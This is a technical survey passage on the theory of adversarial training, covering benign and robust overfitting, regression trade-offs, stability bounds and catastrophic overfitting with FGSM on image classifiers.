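A network can also memorise its training set and remain robust on new data. Overfitting is benign when a model fits noisy training data perfectly, including wrong labels, and still has close to the lowest possible test error. Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024) prove in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* that benign overfitting can occur in adversarial training. In their data model, each input is yμ plus random noise of roughly unit size in every coordinate, and a small share of the labels are wrong.

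The linear classifier w = Σ yᵢxᵢ, which adds up the training examples multiplied by their labels, shows how memorising the training set can affect robustness. It reasonably approximates the network, which behaves almost linearly and gives every example a similar weight throughout training.

With d = 10,000, n = 100, a signal μ of length 6 and ten wrong labels, the sum w contains 80μ plus the noise from all 100 examples. The coefficient is 80 because the ten wrong labels cancel ten of the 90 correct ones. Each example's own noise has a squared length of about 10,000, so it moves the output towards that example's given label by about that much. When the label is wrong, the signal moves the output the other way by only 80 × 36 = 2,880, so w fits the wrong labels too.

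The length of w is about 1,109, which gives the following typical distances from the decision boundary:

| Input | Distance |
|---|---|
| Training example with a correct label | about 11.6 |
| Training example with a wrong label | about 6.4 |
| New example | about 2.6, give or take 1 |

Whether memorisation harms robustness depends on the attack radius, because the memorised noise moves the training examples far from the boundary but does not protect new ones. At a radius of 0.6, memorisation does little harm, and an attacker can fool the classifier on only about 2% of new examples (not counting wrong test labels). At a radius of 4, the classifier would typically still fit its whole training set robustly, but an attacker could fool it on about 92% of new examples, compared with only about 2% for a classifier pointing exactly along μ.

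When no training labels are wrong, a typical new example lies at a distance of ‖μ‖ √(s/(1 + s)) from the decision boundary, where s = n‖μ‖²/d.

| s | Distance as a share of the signal length |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 30% |
| 1 | 71% |
| 10 | 95% |

More data or a stronger signal therefore increases the radius the classifier can tolerate on new inputs. However, the classifier can fit wrong labels only if each example's noise outweighs the signal from all the other examples, which means s must be below about 1.

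The theorem of Wang and colleagues follows this pattern. They train a two-layer network with fixed output weights and small initial weights against an exact ℓ2 attack. Up to constants and logarithms, their main conditions are:

- The dimension d must be at least n‖μ‖² and at least n².
- The quantity n‖μ‖⁴/d must be large. (For smooth activations they require the stronger condition that ‖μ‖⁴ exceeds d.)
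- The training radius must be at most ‖μ‖.
- With ReLU units, the width must be at least of order log n.

Training then drives the robust loss to zero, even on examples with wrong labels, and the clean test error comes close to the share of wrong labels. The robust test error also comes close to that share if ε/‖μ‖ is also below a small constant times √s. The required width is far smaller than in the kernel-regime theorems, and the weights may grow without limit.

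In simulations with 10% wrong labels and a radius equal to a tenth of the signal length, the robust training loss went to zero and the robust test error approached 10%. A weaker signal, a higher dimension or a larger radius raised the robust test error, as the theory predicts. Wang and colleagues saw the same trends on MNIST, which does not satisfy their assumptions.

### Vision transformers

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a simplified vision transformer. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses input-dependent weights, called attention, to set how much each patch contributes to the output. The simplified version has one attention layer and a fixed output layer.

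One patch of each input contains the signal, which is one of two orthogonal vectors of equal length, μ₊ or μ₋, depending on the class. The other patches contain Gaussian noise, and the attacker may move every patch by up to ε. All labels are correct, so the network has to overfit only background noise, which makes this a weaker form of benign overfitting than the one Wang and colleagues study.

The signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, is the signal length divided by the typical length of the noise in a patch, so n·SNR² corresponds to the ratio s above. The theorem distinguishes two ranges of ε:

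- If ε is at most of order ‖μ‖/log m, where m is the width of the attention layer, and n·SNR² is at least a constant, training proceeds much as it would without an adversary. The network learns to attend to the signal.
- If ε is larger but still below some constant fraction of ‖μ‖, the attack cancels the difference between signal and noise that attention would otherwise learn. Attention stays nearly uniform, and the network behaves like a linear model. It then needs n·SNR² of at least order 1/τ, where τ is the target training loss, and training takes longer by a factor equal to the number of patches.

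In both ranges the robust training loss reaches τ, and the robust test error is at most

exp(−C·d·SNR²·(1 − ε/‖μ‖)²) for some constant C.

Zhang and colleagues also show that every classifier has a robust test error of at least 25% once ε reaches ‖μ‖, and call their range of radii almost tight. But robustness becomes impossible at a somewhat smaller radius, because the two signals are at right angles and an attacker can move either one to their midpoint with a perturbation of 0.71‖μ‖.

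The theorem requires the attention layer to have a width of at least order n²/τ², and more if the SNR is far from 1. The patch dimension must be at least n²/τ² times that width. In the synthetic experiments, n was at most 22 and training stopped at a loss of 0.01. At those values, with the constants set to 1, the theorem would require a width of almost five million and a patch dimension above 20 trillion. Zhang and colleagues used a width of 128 and a patch dimension of 1,024. Even so, a curve of constant n·SNR² separated the runs with high test accuracy from those with low accuracy, as the theory predicts. Zhang and colleagues report the same behaviour on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet after adding noise to the images.

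### The size of the attack relative to the signal

The theorem in which memorisation harms robustness and the two in which it is benign all involve a signal and high-dimensional noise, and in all three the robust training loss becomes small.

| | Wang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Li and Li |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | A small share | None | None |
| Signal strength | n‖μ‖⁴/d is large | n·SNR² is at least a constant | SNR is above 1 |
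| Radius | Below a small multiple of √s·‖μ‖ | Below a constant fraction of ‖μ‖ | All but about 1/√d of ‖μ‖ |
| Width | At least order log n | At least order n²/τ² | Order n |
| Robust test error | Near the share of wrong labels | Near zero | At least about 50% |

The attack radius separates the harmful case from the benign ones. Li and Li's attack removes almost the whole signal, while the attacks in both benign theorems leave a substantial part of it. Wrong labels do not explain the difference, because the harmful case has none. A weak signal does not explain it either, because Li and Li's signal is strong even in a single example and easily meets the condition on n·SNR². Width also does not separate the cases.

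Other evidence fits this explanation. In the two researchers' earlier patch model, adversarial training learned the strong feature instead of memorising noise, and in the simulation the attack left 40% of that feature. Wang and colleagues also cite experiments in which a small radius prevented robust overfitting. However, the three theorems use different networks, and Li and Li's power activation further reduces the contribution of a weakened signal. No theorem covers the same network from the benign case to the harmful one as ε increases, and Wang and colleagues leave attacks of moderate strength as an open problem.

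This explanation is harder to apply to real images because nobody knows how strong the learnable signal in a photograph is. The distance between classes is a poor substitute. Shi and colleagues cite a smallest ℓ∞ distance of 0.21 between differently labelled CIFAR-10 images, almost seven times the usual radius of 8/255. A robust classifier for those images therefore exists in principle, but the features a network can learn from 50,000 examples may be much weaker than that distance suggests.

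Rice and colleagues' results give mixed support. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 can have a Euclidean length of up to 1.74, about 3.5 times the ℓ2 radius of 128/255. The smaller ℓ2 attack led to much less overfitting than the ℓ∞ attack on SVHN and CIFAR-10, but only slightly less on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the ℓ2 attack led to more overfitting than the ℓ∞ attack.

### Good robust fits exist, but the loss does not identify them

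Shi and colleagues prove that infinitely many deep ReLU networks can fit their training set robustly and generalise well when the data do not follow a simple signal-and-noise model. Each of these networks has an adversarial training error arbitrarily close to zero and a robust test error of the same order as the best possible.

Their result requires the two classes to be at least 2ε apart in the ℓ∞ norm and ε to be small. The probability of a positive label must also vary smoothly with the input and stay away from 50%. If it varies smoothly enough, a number of parameters proportional to n is sufficient. This is consistent with Li and Li's exponential lower bound, which allows data without such smoothness.

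Part of the proof divides the excess robust error into two pieces. For any classifier f, the excess robust error is at most

(robust error of f − clean error of f) + (clean error of f − lowest possible clean error).

A classifier does well if it is accurate on clean inputs and few of those inputs are close to its decision boundary.

A classifier can fit every training label, including wrong ones, with little harm to its accuracy or robustness. Suppose we start with a robust classifier and change its output only within balls of radius ε around the mislabelled training examples, so that it fits their labels. An attacker who can move an input by up to ε can exploit such a ball only if the input starts within 2ε of the mislabelled example. If inputs are spread evenly over a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and there are 10,000 wrong labels and ε = 0.01 in the ℓ∞ norm, the affected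 region takes up at most about 10⁻¹⁰ of the cube. Infinitely many classifiers have this property, because we can vary the shape of the changed regions or the size of the output without affecting the predictions that matter.

This argument starts with a robust classifier and Li and Li's starts with a fragile one, but both produce functions that fit the training set robustly, so the training loss does not distinguish between them. Shi and colleagues also use the true data distribution to build their networks, whereas a training algorithm has only the n examples. Their theorem therefore shows that over-parameterisation does not make robust overfitting inevitable, but it gives no reason to expect gradient descent to find a good solution.

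### Why the guarantees weaken as training continues

Stability analysis instead examines the training algorithm by comparing two runs whose datasets differ in one example. If the final networks are almost the same, no single example can have much effect, so the average loss on new data must be close to the training loss.

Suppose two training runs use datasets that differ in one example. If the loss is convex and smooth, a small gradient step on a shared example never moves their weights further apart. Only the differing example can separate them, and its influence shrinks like 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. This argument fails in adversarial training because the worst perturbation can change abruptly when the weights change slightly. According to *PRBench* (2025), Xiao and colleagues introduced approximate smoothness in 2022 to handle this. It allows the gradient to change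 by an extra amount J even between nearly identical weights. Two allowed perturbations of an input are at most 2ε apart, so J is at most proportional to ε.

For a convex robust loss, each step of size α can now separate the runs by an additional αJ. After T steps the difference in loss is at most

K·αT·(J + 2K/n),

where K is the largest gradient norm. More data reduces the second term but not the first, which grows with both the radius and the length of training. This matches the experiments, in which stopping early helps and smaller attacks often lead to less overfitting.

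The match is only qualitative. The bound is an upper limit, so its growth does not prove that the gap grows. It also assumes convexity, and in a deep network two runs can separate much faster. The bound ignores the data, so it cannot be used to distinguish the benign cases above from the harmful one.

### Robustness on tasks outside the training set

The last result concerns generalisation to new tasks through in-context learning, where a transformer receives a few labelled examples of a task as part of its input and classifies a further input without changing its weights. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) studies transformers with linear attention, which omits the usual softmax. During training, the attacker perturbs only the input to be classified, not the labelled examples.

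Each task is a two-class problem with Gaussian inputs. All tasks share the same mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, but each applies its own random rotation to the inputs. A new task almost certainly has a rotation not seen in training, so memorising the training tasks is not enough.

Before the rotation, the best robust classifier for such a task has weights (Σ + κI)⁻¹μ, where κ is zero without an attack and grows with the attack radius. Suppose there are two features with mean 1 and variances 1 and 0.01. The best clean classifier gives the second feature 100 times as much weight as the first because its variance is 100 times smaller. At a radius of 1.11, κ equals 1 and the robust classifier gives the second feature only about twice as much weight. An attack of that radius makes the clean classifier misclassify about 84% of inputs and the robust one about 31%.

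Kumano proves that adversarial training finds the robust classifier if it reaches a global minimum. The transformer needs at least r layers, where r is the number of distinct variances among the directions in which μ has a component. The attack radius must be smaller than ‖μ‖, and the weights must stay below a fixed bound. For T training tasks and N labelled examples per task, the robust error exceeds the best possible by at most order 1/√T + 1/N. If there is an attacker and r is at least 2, the robust error at the global minimum of standard training stays above the best possible by a constant, even with unlimited data.

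This is a different route to robustness from benign overfitting. The network's size is fixed while the number of tasks grows, so the network has less capacity to memorise each one.

The theorem also assumes that training finds the global minimum. Kumano proves this for gradient flow only when the model has two layers, r is at most 2, and training changes only the last layer's key-query matrix, which determines how strongly inputs attend to one another. Experiments suggest that training can also succeed outside these conditions. With r = 10, a ten-layer linear transformer trained with Adam came very close to the best possible robust error, and a two-layer one did almost as well.

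Adversarial training also made six-layer transformers with ordinary softmax attention more robust on image classes they had not seen in training. On Caltech-256, robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 27.6% to 52.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 77.4% to 67.0%.

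## Regression, over-parameterisation and the cost in clean accuracy

In classification, the robust loss can keep falling as the weights grow, so only their direction matters in the end. In regression, squared loss also penalises predictions that overshoot the target, which keeps the weights finite. For a linear model, one can calculate the robust minimiser and its error on clean and perturbed inputs, and so measure how much robustness increases the clean error.

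### When the robust minimiser still fits the data

For a linear model, the adversary can increase an error of size |y − w·x| to |y − w·x| + ε‖w‖ₚ* and no further, so the robust loss is

R(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ (|yᵢ − w·xᵢ| + ε‖w‖ₚ*)².

Take the single example x = (3, 4) with target 1, and ℓ2 perturbations. Among weight vectors of length a, the one pointing along x gives the largest prediction, 5a, so the minimiser lies in that direction. As long as a is at most 1/5, the quantity inside the square is

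1 − 5a + εa = 1 − (5 − ε)a.

Each unit of length removes 5 units of error but lets the adversary add up to ε. If ε is below 5, lengthening w therefore reduces the robust loss until the error reaches zero at a = 1/5. Beyond that point, both the error and the adversary's contribution grow. The minimiser is w = (0.12, 0.16), which fits the clean point exactly and has a robust loss of ε²/25. If ε is above 5, the minimiser is w = 0, with a loss of 1. At ε = 5, every length from 0 to 1/5 gives the same minimum loss.

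As the radius grows, the solution stays the same at first and then collapses abruptly. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ‖w‖₂² to the squared error, instead shrinks the solution for every positive λ. Its length here is 5/(25 + λ), which is always below 1/5. The squared error is flat at an exact fit, so even a tiny penalty moves the weights away from it. The absolute value in the robust loss has a sharp corner there, so a small radius leaves the solution unchanged.

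Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, prove the general version. Suppose there are more parameters than examples and the inputs are linearly independent. The minimum-norm interpolator, with the norm dual to the attack's, minimises the robust loss if and only if

ε ≤ 1/(n maxᵢ |αᵢ|),

where αᵢ is the rate at which the smallest norm that fits all the targets grows with the target yᵢ. To see where this comes from, let the model miss target i by a small amount r. The error on that example rises by r. In return the norm can shrink by |αᵢ|r, which takes ε|αᵢ|r away from the adversary on each of the n examples. Missing the target pays only if nε|αᵢ| exceeds 1. In the example above, α is 1/5 and the threshold is 5.

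Below the threshold, adversarial training with ℓ2 attacks ends at the minimum-ℓ2-norm interpolator, the same solution that clean gradient descent reaches when started from zero. With ℓ∞ attacks, adversarial training ends instead at the interpolator with the smallest ℓ1 norm.

At the other extreme, w = 0 is a minimiser if and only if ε is at least ‖Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ‖ₚ / Σᵢ|yᵢ|. The two thresholds coincide when there is one example, but they usually differ. For the inputs (2, 0) and (0, 1), both with target 1, the ℓ2 minimiser fits both points exactly up to a radius of about 0.56 and becomes zero at about 1.12. Between those radii, it is nonzero but does not fit both points exactly. In simulations with 60 examples and 200 features, Ribeiro and colleagues saw the training error drop abruptly to zero at the predicted radius, whereas the error of ridge regression and the Lasso (which penalises the ℓ1 norm)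 approached zero gradually.

Above the interpolation threshold, adversarial training with ℓ2 attacks behaves much like ridge regression, and with ℓ∞ attacks much like the Lasso. The right Lasso penalty depends on how noisy the targets are, which one rarely knows. For ℓ∞ attacks, Ribeiro and colleagues prove an error bound of the same order as the Lasso's whenever ε exceeds three times ‖Σᵢ ηᵢxᵢ‖_∞ / Σᵢ|ηᵢ|, where ηᵢ is the noise in target i. This ratio stays the same when all the noise is scaled by the same factor, so ε can be chosen without knowing the noise level. With Gaussian noise and enough data, however, the required radius lies above the interpolation threshold, so the guarantee does not cover the solutions that fit every target.

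### Gradient descent on a stream of new examples

*Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) studies both the minimiser and the path training takes to it. Training uses streaming stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step draws a new example, finds its exact worst ℓ2 perturbation and takes a gradient step of size γ/d. The framework also covers logistic regression and mixtures of two Gaussian classes, but the most detailed results are for least squares with a single class, with mean-zero Gaussian inputs and a target of w*·x, possibly with Gaussian noise.

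The prediction error on a new input is then Gaussian too. Let E be its mean square, the clean risk. Its mean absolute value is √(2E/π), so averaging the robust loss over new inputs gives the adversarial risk

A = E + 2cε‖w‖√E + ε²‖w‖², with c = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80.

Write K for the covariance matrix of the inputs and q for the ratio ‖w‖/√E. Half the gradient of A is

(1 + cεq) [K(w − w*) + Λw], with Λ = (ε² + cε/q)/(1 + cεq).

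The bracket is the gradient of ridge regression with penalty Λ. Adversarial training therefore acts like ridge regression with an adaptive penalty and learning rate. When the error is large compared with the weights, q is small and the penalty is large. As the fit improves, q rises, the penalty falls and the effective learning rate increases.

In high dimensions the randomness of SGD averages out, and the risk follows a set of ordinary differential equations. Let time t be the number of steps divided by d. For a direction j in which the inputs have variance λⱼ, let bⱼ be the component of w*, Pⱼ the squared component of w, and Cⱼ the product of the two components. With g = γ(1 + cεq), the equations for this case are

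dCⱼ/dt = −g[(λⱼ + Λ)Cⱼ − λⱼbⱼ²]

dPⱼ/dt = −2g[(λⱼ + Λ)Pⱼ − λⱼCⱼ] + γ²λⱼA/d.

The last term comes from the noise in single-example gradients. Summing over the directions gives ‖w‖² and E, which determine q, Λ and A, so the calculation can continue without any other quantities. Sabelli proves that over any fixed time span, the gap between the actual and predicted risk shrinks almost as fast as 1/√d.

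If q settles down, setting both derivatives to zero gives the limit:

Cⱼ = λⱼbⱼ²/(λⱼ + Λ) and Pⱼ = (λⱼbⱼ/(λⱼ + Λ))² + γ²λⱼA/(2dg(λⱼ + Λ)).

These values determine ‖w‖² and E, whose ratio must equal the q² used to calculate the values. This is the fixed-point equation for the limit. Sabelli proves that q stays within fixed bounds and that, under a condition on ε, the equation has only one admissible solution. The condition is lenient for inputs with variance 1 in every direction, allowing any radius up to about 109. But Sabelli assumes that q converges, and supports this assumption with simulations.

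The equation is easy to solve in one case. Let the inputs have variance 1 in every direction, let w* have length 1, and let there be no label noise. At ε = 1 the solution is q = 1 and Λ = 1 for every γ below 2. In each direction SGD settles near half of w*, which is the ridge solution, but tiny fluctuations in all d directions add up, and the final adversarial risk is

0.90/(1 − γ/2).

A learning rate of 0.5 therefore leaves the risk a third above its minimum, and a learning rate of 1 doubles it.

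As γ goes to zero, the limit approaches the true minimiser, which again changes form at two thresholds. In the same noiseless setting, the minimiser is w* for ε up to √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, a shrunken w* for ε between that value and √(π/2) ≈ 1.25, and zero for larger ε. Ribeiro and colleagues prove a formula for the threshold above which the minimiser is zero on finite datasets, and its value also approaches √(π/2) as the number of examples grows.

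The example also suggests why a constant learning rate causes trouble. Let ŵ be the minimiser of A. The expected squared distance from w to ŵ changes at the rate

−γ(w − ŵ)·∇A(w) + γ² (tr K/d) A(w),

where tr K is the total variance of the inputs. Near ŵ the first term goes to zero. The second does not, because the adversarial risk is positive even at its minimum. Whatever constant γ one picks, there is a neighbourhood of ŵ in which the average step leads away from it, so no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards ŵ. In clean least squares without noise, E takes the place of A and vanishes at the solution, so every γ below 2d/tr K works.

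The remedy is to reduce the learning rate as training proceeds. Sabelli derives the step that most reduces the distance to ŵ and the step that most reduces the adversarial risk. Both require knowing w*, so they can serve only as benchmarks. The second can be much smaller than the first when the inputs vary far more in some directions than in others, particularly at small radii.

Constant steps can also fail in repeated training on a fixed dataset, but for a different reason. A minimiser that fits the data sits at a corner of the loss. In the one-example case with ε = 1, the slope jumps from −1.6 to 2.4 as the length of w passes 1/5. Full-batch gradient descent with a constant step keeps jumping across that corner even though it has no sampling noise. The larger difference is that each SGD step on a stream uses a new example, so there is nothing to memorise. Training and test error are therefore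 the same, and these equations cannot describe robust overfitting.

### What robustness costs with unlimited data

The formula for A also shows why no model can minimise both clean and adversarial risk when the targets are noisy. Clean risk is lowest at w*, where shortening w slightly hardly changes E but lowers both terms that contain ‖w‖. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, work out the full trade-off for Gaussian inputs with equal variance in every direction. In this setting, every linear model that achieves the best possible trade-off is a scaled-down copy of w*.

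The table applies their formulas to true weights of length 1, noise of variance 1 and a test radius of 0.5.

| Share of w* kept | Clean risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 80% | 1.04 | 1.85 |
| 60% | 1.16 | 1.77 |
| 52% | 1.23 | 1.76 |
| 0% | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The most robust model keeps about half of w*, and its clean risk is 23% above the minimum. A model that keeps 80% of w* gets about two thirds of the possible reduction in adversarial risk, with a clean risk only 4% above the minimum.

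More data cannot improve on this curve. Javanmard and colleagues prove that, as the number of examples per parameter goes to infinity, adversarial training can reach any point on it with a suitable training radius.

With limited data, adversarial training can improve performance on clean inputs. When there are fewer examples than parameters, Javanmard and colleagues find that the clean risk falls as the training radius increases from small to moderate values, because shrinking the weights also removes some of the noise in them. (In a finite dataset, the risk should first stay flat while the radius is below the interpolation threshold, because the solution does not change there.) With ten examples per parameter, the benefit almost vanishes and the clean risk soon rises with the radius. They cite similar results from other researchers' experiments on neural networks, where adversarial training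 usually lowered clean accuracy but raised it when training examples were scarce.

### More parameters can make robustness worse

Clean risk often shows double descent. As the number of parameters grows, the risk rises to a peak where the model can only just fit the training data, then falls again. Javanmard and colleagues find the same shape under adversarial training, and a larger radius moves the peak to more parameters per example. This is consistent with simulations by Ribeiro and colleagues, in which the interpolation threshold, the radius below which the minimiser fits the data, rose with the number of features per example. A larger radius therefore requires more parameters before the minimiser fits the data.

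In linear regression, adding parameters also means adding input dimensions. *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022) separates the two with a random-features model, a two-layer network whose first layer has fixed random weights. Adversarial training adjusts only the N output weights. The targets are a noisy linear function of d-dimensional Gaussian inputs, and the sample size n grows in proportion to N and d.

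In their setting, the risk without an adversary is lowest when the network is infinitely wide, but extra width often increases the adversarial risk. With three examples per input dimension, no label noise and a radius of up to 0.5, the adversarial risk reaches its minimum at a finite width and then rises. At radii of 1 or more, with noise of variance 0.5, it rises to a peak and then falls, but at every width it stays above 1.5, the risk of a model that always predicts zero.

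This is consistent with Bubeck and Sellke's law on smooth fits, which applies only to models whose training error is below the noise level. A smaller model with some training error can also be smooth, and Hassani and Javanmard argue that such a model may be more robust.

Their result may not carry over to networks that learn their features. They cite experiments in which wider networks had lower clean error but less stable predictions under perturbation. Rice and colleagues, however, generally found lower robust test error in wider networks on CIFAR-10. The targets in the random-features model are also linear in the inputs, so the extra nonlinear features capture no real structure in the task.

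### Interpolators without noise and with it

Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) show in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* that the distortion caused by fitting noise is only part of the reason interpolating models are weak against adversaries. Their targets are exactly w*·x, with ‖w*‖₂ = 1 and independent Gaussian inputs. They compare the minimum-ℓ2-norm interpolator with ridge regression, both trained without an adversary. At test time the adversary may move inputs by up to ε in Euclidean distance, but only at right angles to w*, so the correct answer never changes.

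With eight times as many dimensions as examples, the interpolator recovers only an eighth of w*. It also has a component of length 0.33 at right angles to w*, which is useless on average and which the adversary can exploit. At ε = 0.4, the formula gives an adversarial risk of 1.09, compared with 1.00 for always predicting zero. A ridge penalty shrinks the useless component faster than the useful one, so a positive penalty gives the lowest adversarial risk.

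At this radius, even the best penalty lowers the adversarial risk only to about 0.999, and it does so by removing nearly all of the weights, which raises the clean risk from 0.875 to about 0.97. With so few examples, shrinkage can stop the interpolator from doing harm but cannot turn it into a good robust model.

Donhauser and colleagues did not study adversarially trained regression because, they argued, the usual ℓ2 adversarial training prevents interpolation. The later theorem by Ribeiro and colleagues shows that this holds only above the threshold radius. Below it, adversarial training returns the interpolator that Donhauser and colleagues criticise. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) notes that the earlier linear results do not rule out other interpolators doing better.

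Label noise is a further problem, even when the overfitting looks benign, as Hao and Zhang argue in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024). A rough calculation for an interpolator trained without an adversary shows how this can happen. Suppose the target depends on one input of variance 1, with a true weight of 1 and label noise of variance 1. There are also 10,000 irrelevant inputs of variance 0.001, and 100 training examples. The minimum-norm interpolator gives the relevant input a weight of about 0.91 and fits the noise with thousands of small weights on the irrelevant inputs.

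Those small weights barely matter on clean data because the inputs they multiply are weak. The clean risk is about 1.03, within 3% of the best possible. But fitting the noise through weak inputs takes weights that are large in total, so the whole weight vector has a length of about 3.3 instead of 1. At a radius of 0.5, the adversarial risk is about 6.4, compared with 2.05 for the true weights. Weaker irrelevant inputs interfere less with the weight on the relevant input, but fitting the noise then requires an even longer weight vector.

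Adversarial training can avoid this problem in classification. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) prove that under moderate perturbations an adversarially trained linear classifier can fit noisy labels and still achieve nearly the lowest possible clean and robust error.

### Whether the clean cost is avoidable

The unavoidable loss of clean accuracy that Javanmard and colleagues calculate depends partly on how they define an error. Their adversary may move an input x along the true weights w*, which changes the true value w*·x, but the model must still predict the original target. Even a model with the true weights does badly by that standard. If the adversary can move inputs only at right angles to w*, as in the work of Donhauser and colleagues, the true weights are best on both clean and perturbed inputs. Any remaining conflict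 between clean and robust accuracy must then come from having too little data to find those weights.

That conflict can still occur. Suppose the true weights are (1, 1, 0) and the only training example is (1, 0, 0), with target 1. Clean training from zero gives w = (1, 0, 0). Now let the adversary add or subtract (1, −1, 1), which leaves the true value unchanged. The robust loss is zero only if w fits the example and is orthogonal to this direction, and the minimum-norm w that does both is (1, 0.5, −0.5). If new inputs have variance 0.1 in the second coordinate and 1 in the third, with no correlation between coordinates, adversarial training raises the clean risk from 0.1 to 0.275. It moves the second weight closer to its true value but moves the third away from its true value, and an error in the third weight adds ten times as much to the risk as an equal error in the second.

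Unlabelled inputs can fix this. According to Javanmard and colleagues, Raghunathan and colleagues suggested in 2019 that extra unlabelled data can reduce the trade-off in some cases. In the example, unlabelled inputs show which coordinates vary most. One can then choose, from all the weights that fit the training data and resist the attack, those whose predictions on the unlabelled inputs are closest to the clean-trained model's. The result is about (1, 0.91, −0.09), with a clean risk of about 0.009. This choice can never have a higher clean risk than the clean-trained model, because the true weights also fit the training data and resist the attack, so moving from the clean-trained model to the nearest such weights cannot increase the distance to the true ones. The argument requires noiseless targets and an attack that preserves the correct answer.

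Deep networks usually still pay a price. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy both in Allen-Zhu and Li's ResNet-34 and in Kumano's softmax transformers.

For images, the loss of clean accuracy may come more from limited data and imperfect training than from a true conflict between accuracy and robustness. CIFAR-10 images with different labels are much further apart than the usual attack radius, so the attack seldom seems to change what an image shows. Extra images also helped Rice and colleagues, who reached their lowest robust test error by combining them with early stopping. A standard classifier labelled those images, much as the clean-trained model supplies the reference predictions in the three-weight example.

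## Training choices that change the solution a deep network reaches

In linear models, we can compute the worst perturbation exactly and often predict which solution training selects. For deep networks, the best evidence comes from experiments that change one part of training, such as the attack, the optimiser or the learning rate. The attack matters most, because a poor one can leave a network with almost no robustness even when its training loss is very low.

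### Single-step attacks and sudden collapse

Training against seven-step PGD takes about eight gradient computations per update, whereas FGSM takes two. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) tested whether FGSM is enough. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and evaluated it against 50-step PGD with ten random restarts. In some runs, the training attack started at a random point in the perturbation ball, took one step and clipped the result back into the ball. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

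| Training attack | Clean images | Against PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.2 | 0.0 |
| FGSM, stopped early | 71.1 | 38.9 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.3 | 44.0 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.8 | 46.1 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.1 | 0.0 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.5 | 50.7 |

The zeros are cases of what Wong and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy against PGD suddenly drops to zero even on the training images. Robust overfitting is gradual and lowers accuracy only on new images.

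Wong and colleagues conclude that FGSM with a random start is as effective as PGD training. That holds against older published results, but under their own fast training schedule, PGD was 4.6 points more robust and took 69 minutes instead of 12. Single-step training can still produce genuine robustness. For small MNIST networks trained at a radius of 0.3, exact verification showed that 96.8% of test images were safe from every perturbation within a radius of 0.1 after FGSM training, and 96.7% after PGD training.

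Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked a network's robustness as it collapsed during training. Around epoch 23, test accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy against FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD was at most 5% above the loss under FGSM. The network had become very good at resisting the single perturbation that FGSM computes but had lost its resistance to others.

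### How training can defeat its own attack

A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose an adversary can change one input coordinate by any δ between −1 and 1, and the correctly signed output is

h(δ) = 1 + δ − cδ³,

where c is a parameter that training adjusts. The slope at the unperturbed input is 1 whatever c is, so FGSM always moves to δ = −1. The output there is c, so training increases c.

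| c | Output at the FGSM perturbation | Lowest output in the ball |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 4/3 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −1 |

FGSM finds the worst perturbation up to c = 1/3. Above that value it misses the worst perturbation, but increasing c still lowers the robust loss until c = 4/3. Beyond 4/3, the worst perturbation is δ = 1, and every training step lowers the surrogate loss but raises the robust loss. An attack with more steps does not always find the worst perturbation either. At c = 3, PGD with small steps from the unperturbed input stops at δ = −1/3, where the output is 0.78. It reaches δ = 1 only if it starts above 1/3, which is why careful evaluations restart the attack from several random points.

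FGSM is exact when the loss is linear throughout the perturbation ball around an image. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure how close a network comes to this with gradient alignment, the average cosine between the input gradients at the image and at a random point in the ball. In the run that collapsed, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch.

A collapse does not require over-parameterisation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced one in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, trained at a radius of 10/255. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel noise, so tiny changes to the input switched many ReLU units on or off. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse.

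They also explain why FGSM works early in training. For a randomly initialised network of this type, they prove that alignment is at least 0.5 in the limit of many filters and image patches, and close to 1 for small radii. In ResNet-18, it starts at about 0.85. The non-linearity that defeats the attack therefore has to develop during training.

### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues thought a random start helps because training covers the whole ball of allowed perturbations instead of only its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD perturbations that they had moved to the corners. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so the network did not need examples from the interior.

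They argue that a random start helps by making perturbations shorter, which improves the linear approximation. If the step is a times ε, the root-mean-square length of the perturbation, as a share of the longest possible, is

√(1/3 + a²/2 − a³/6).

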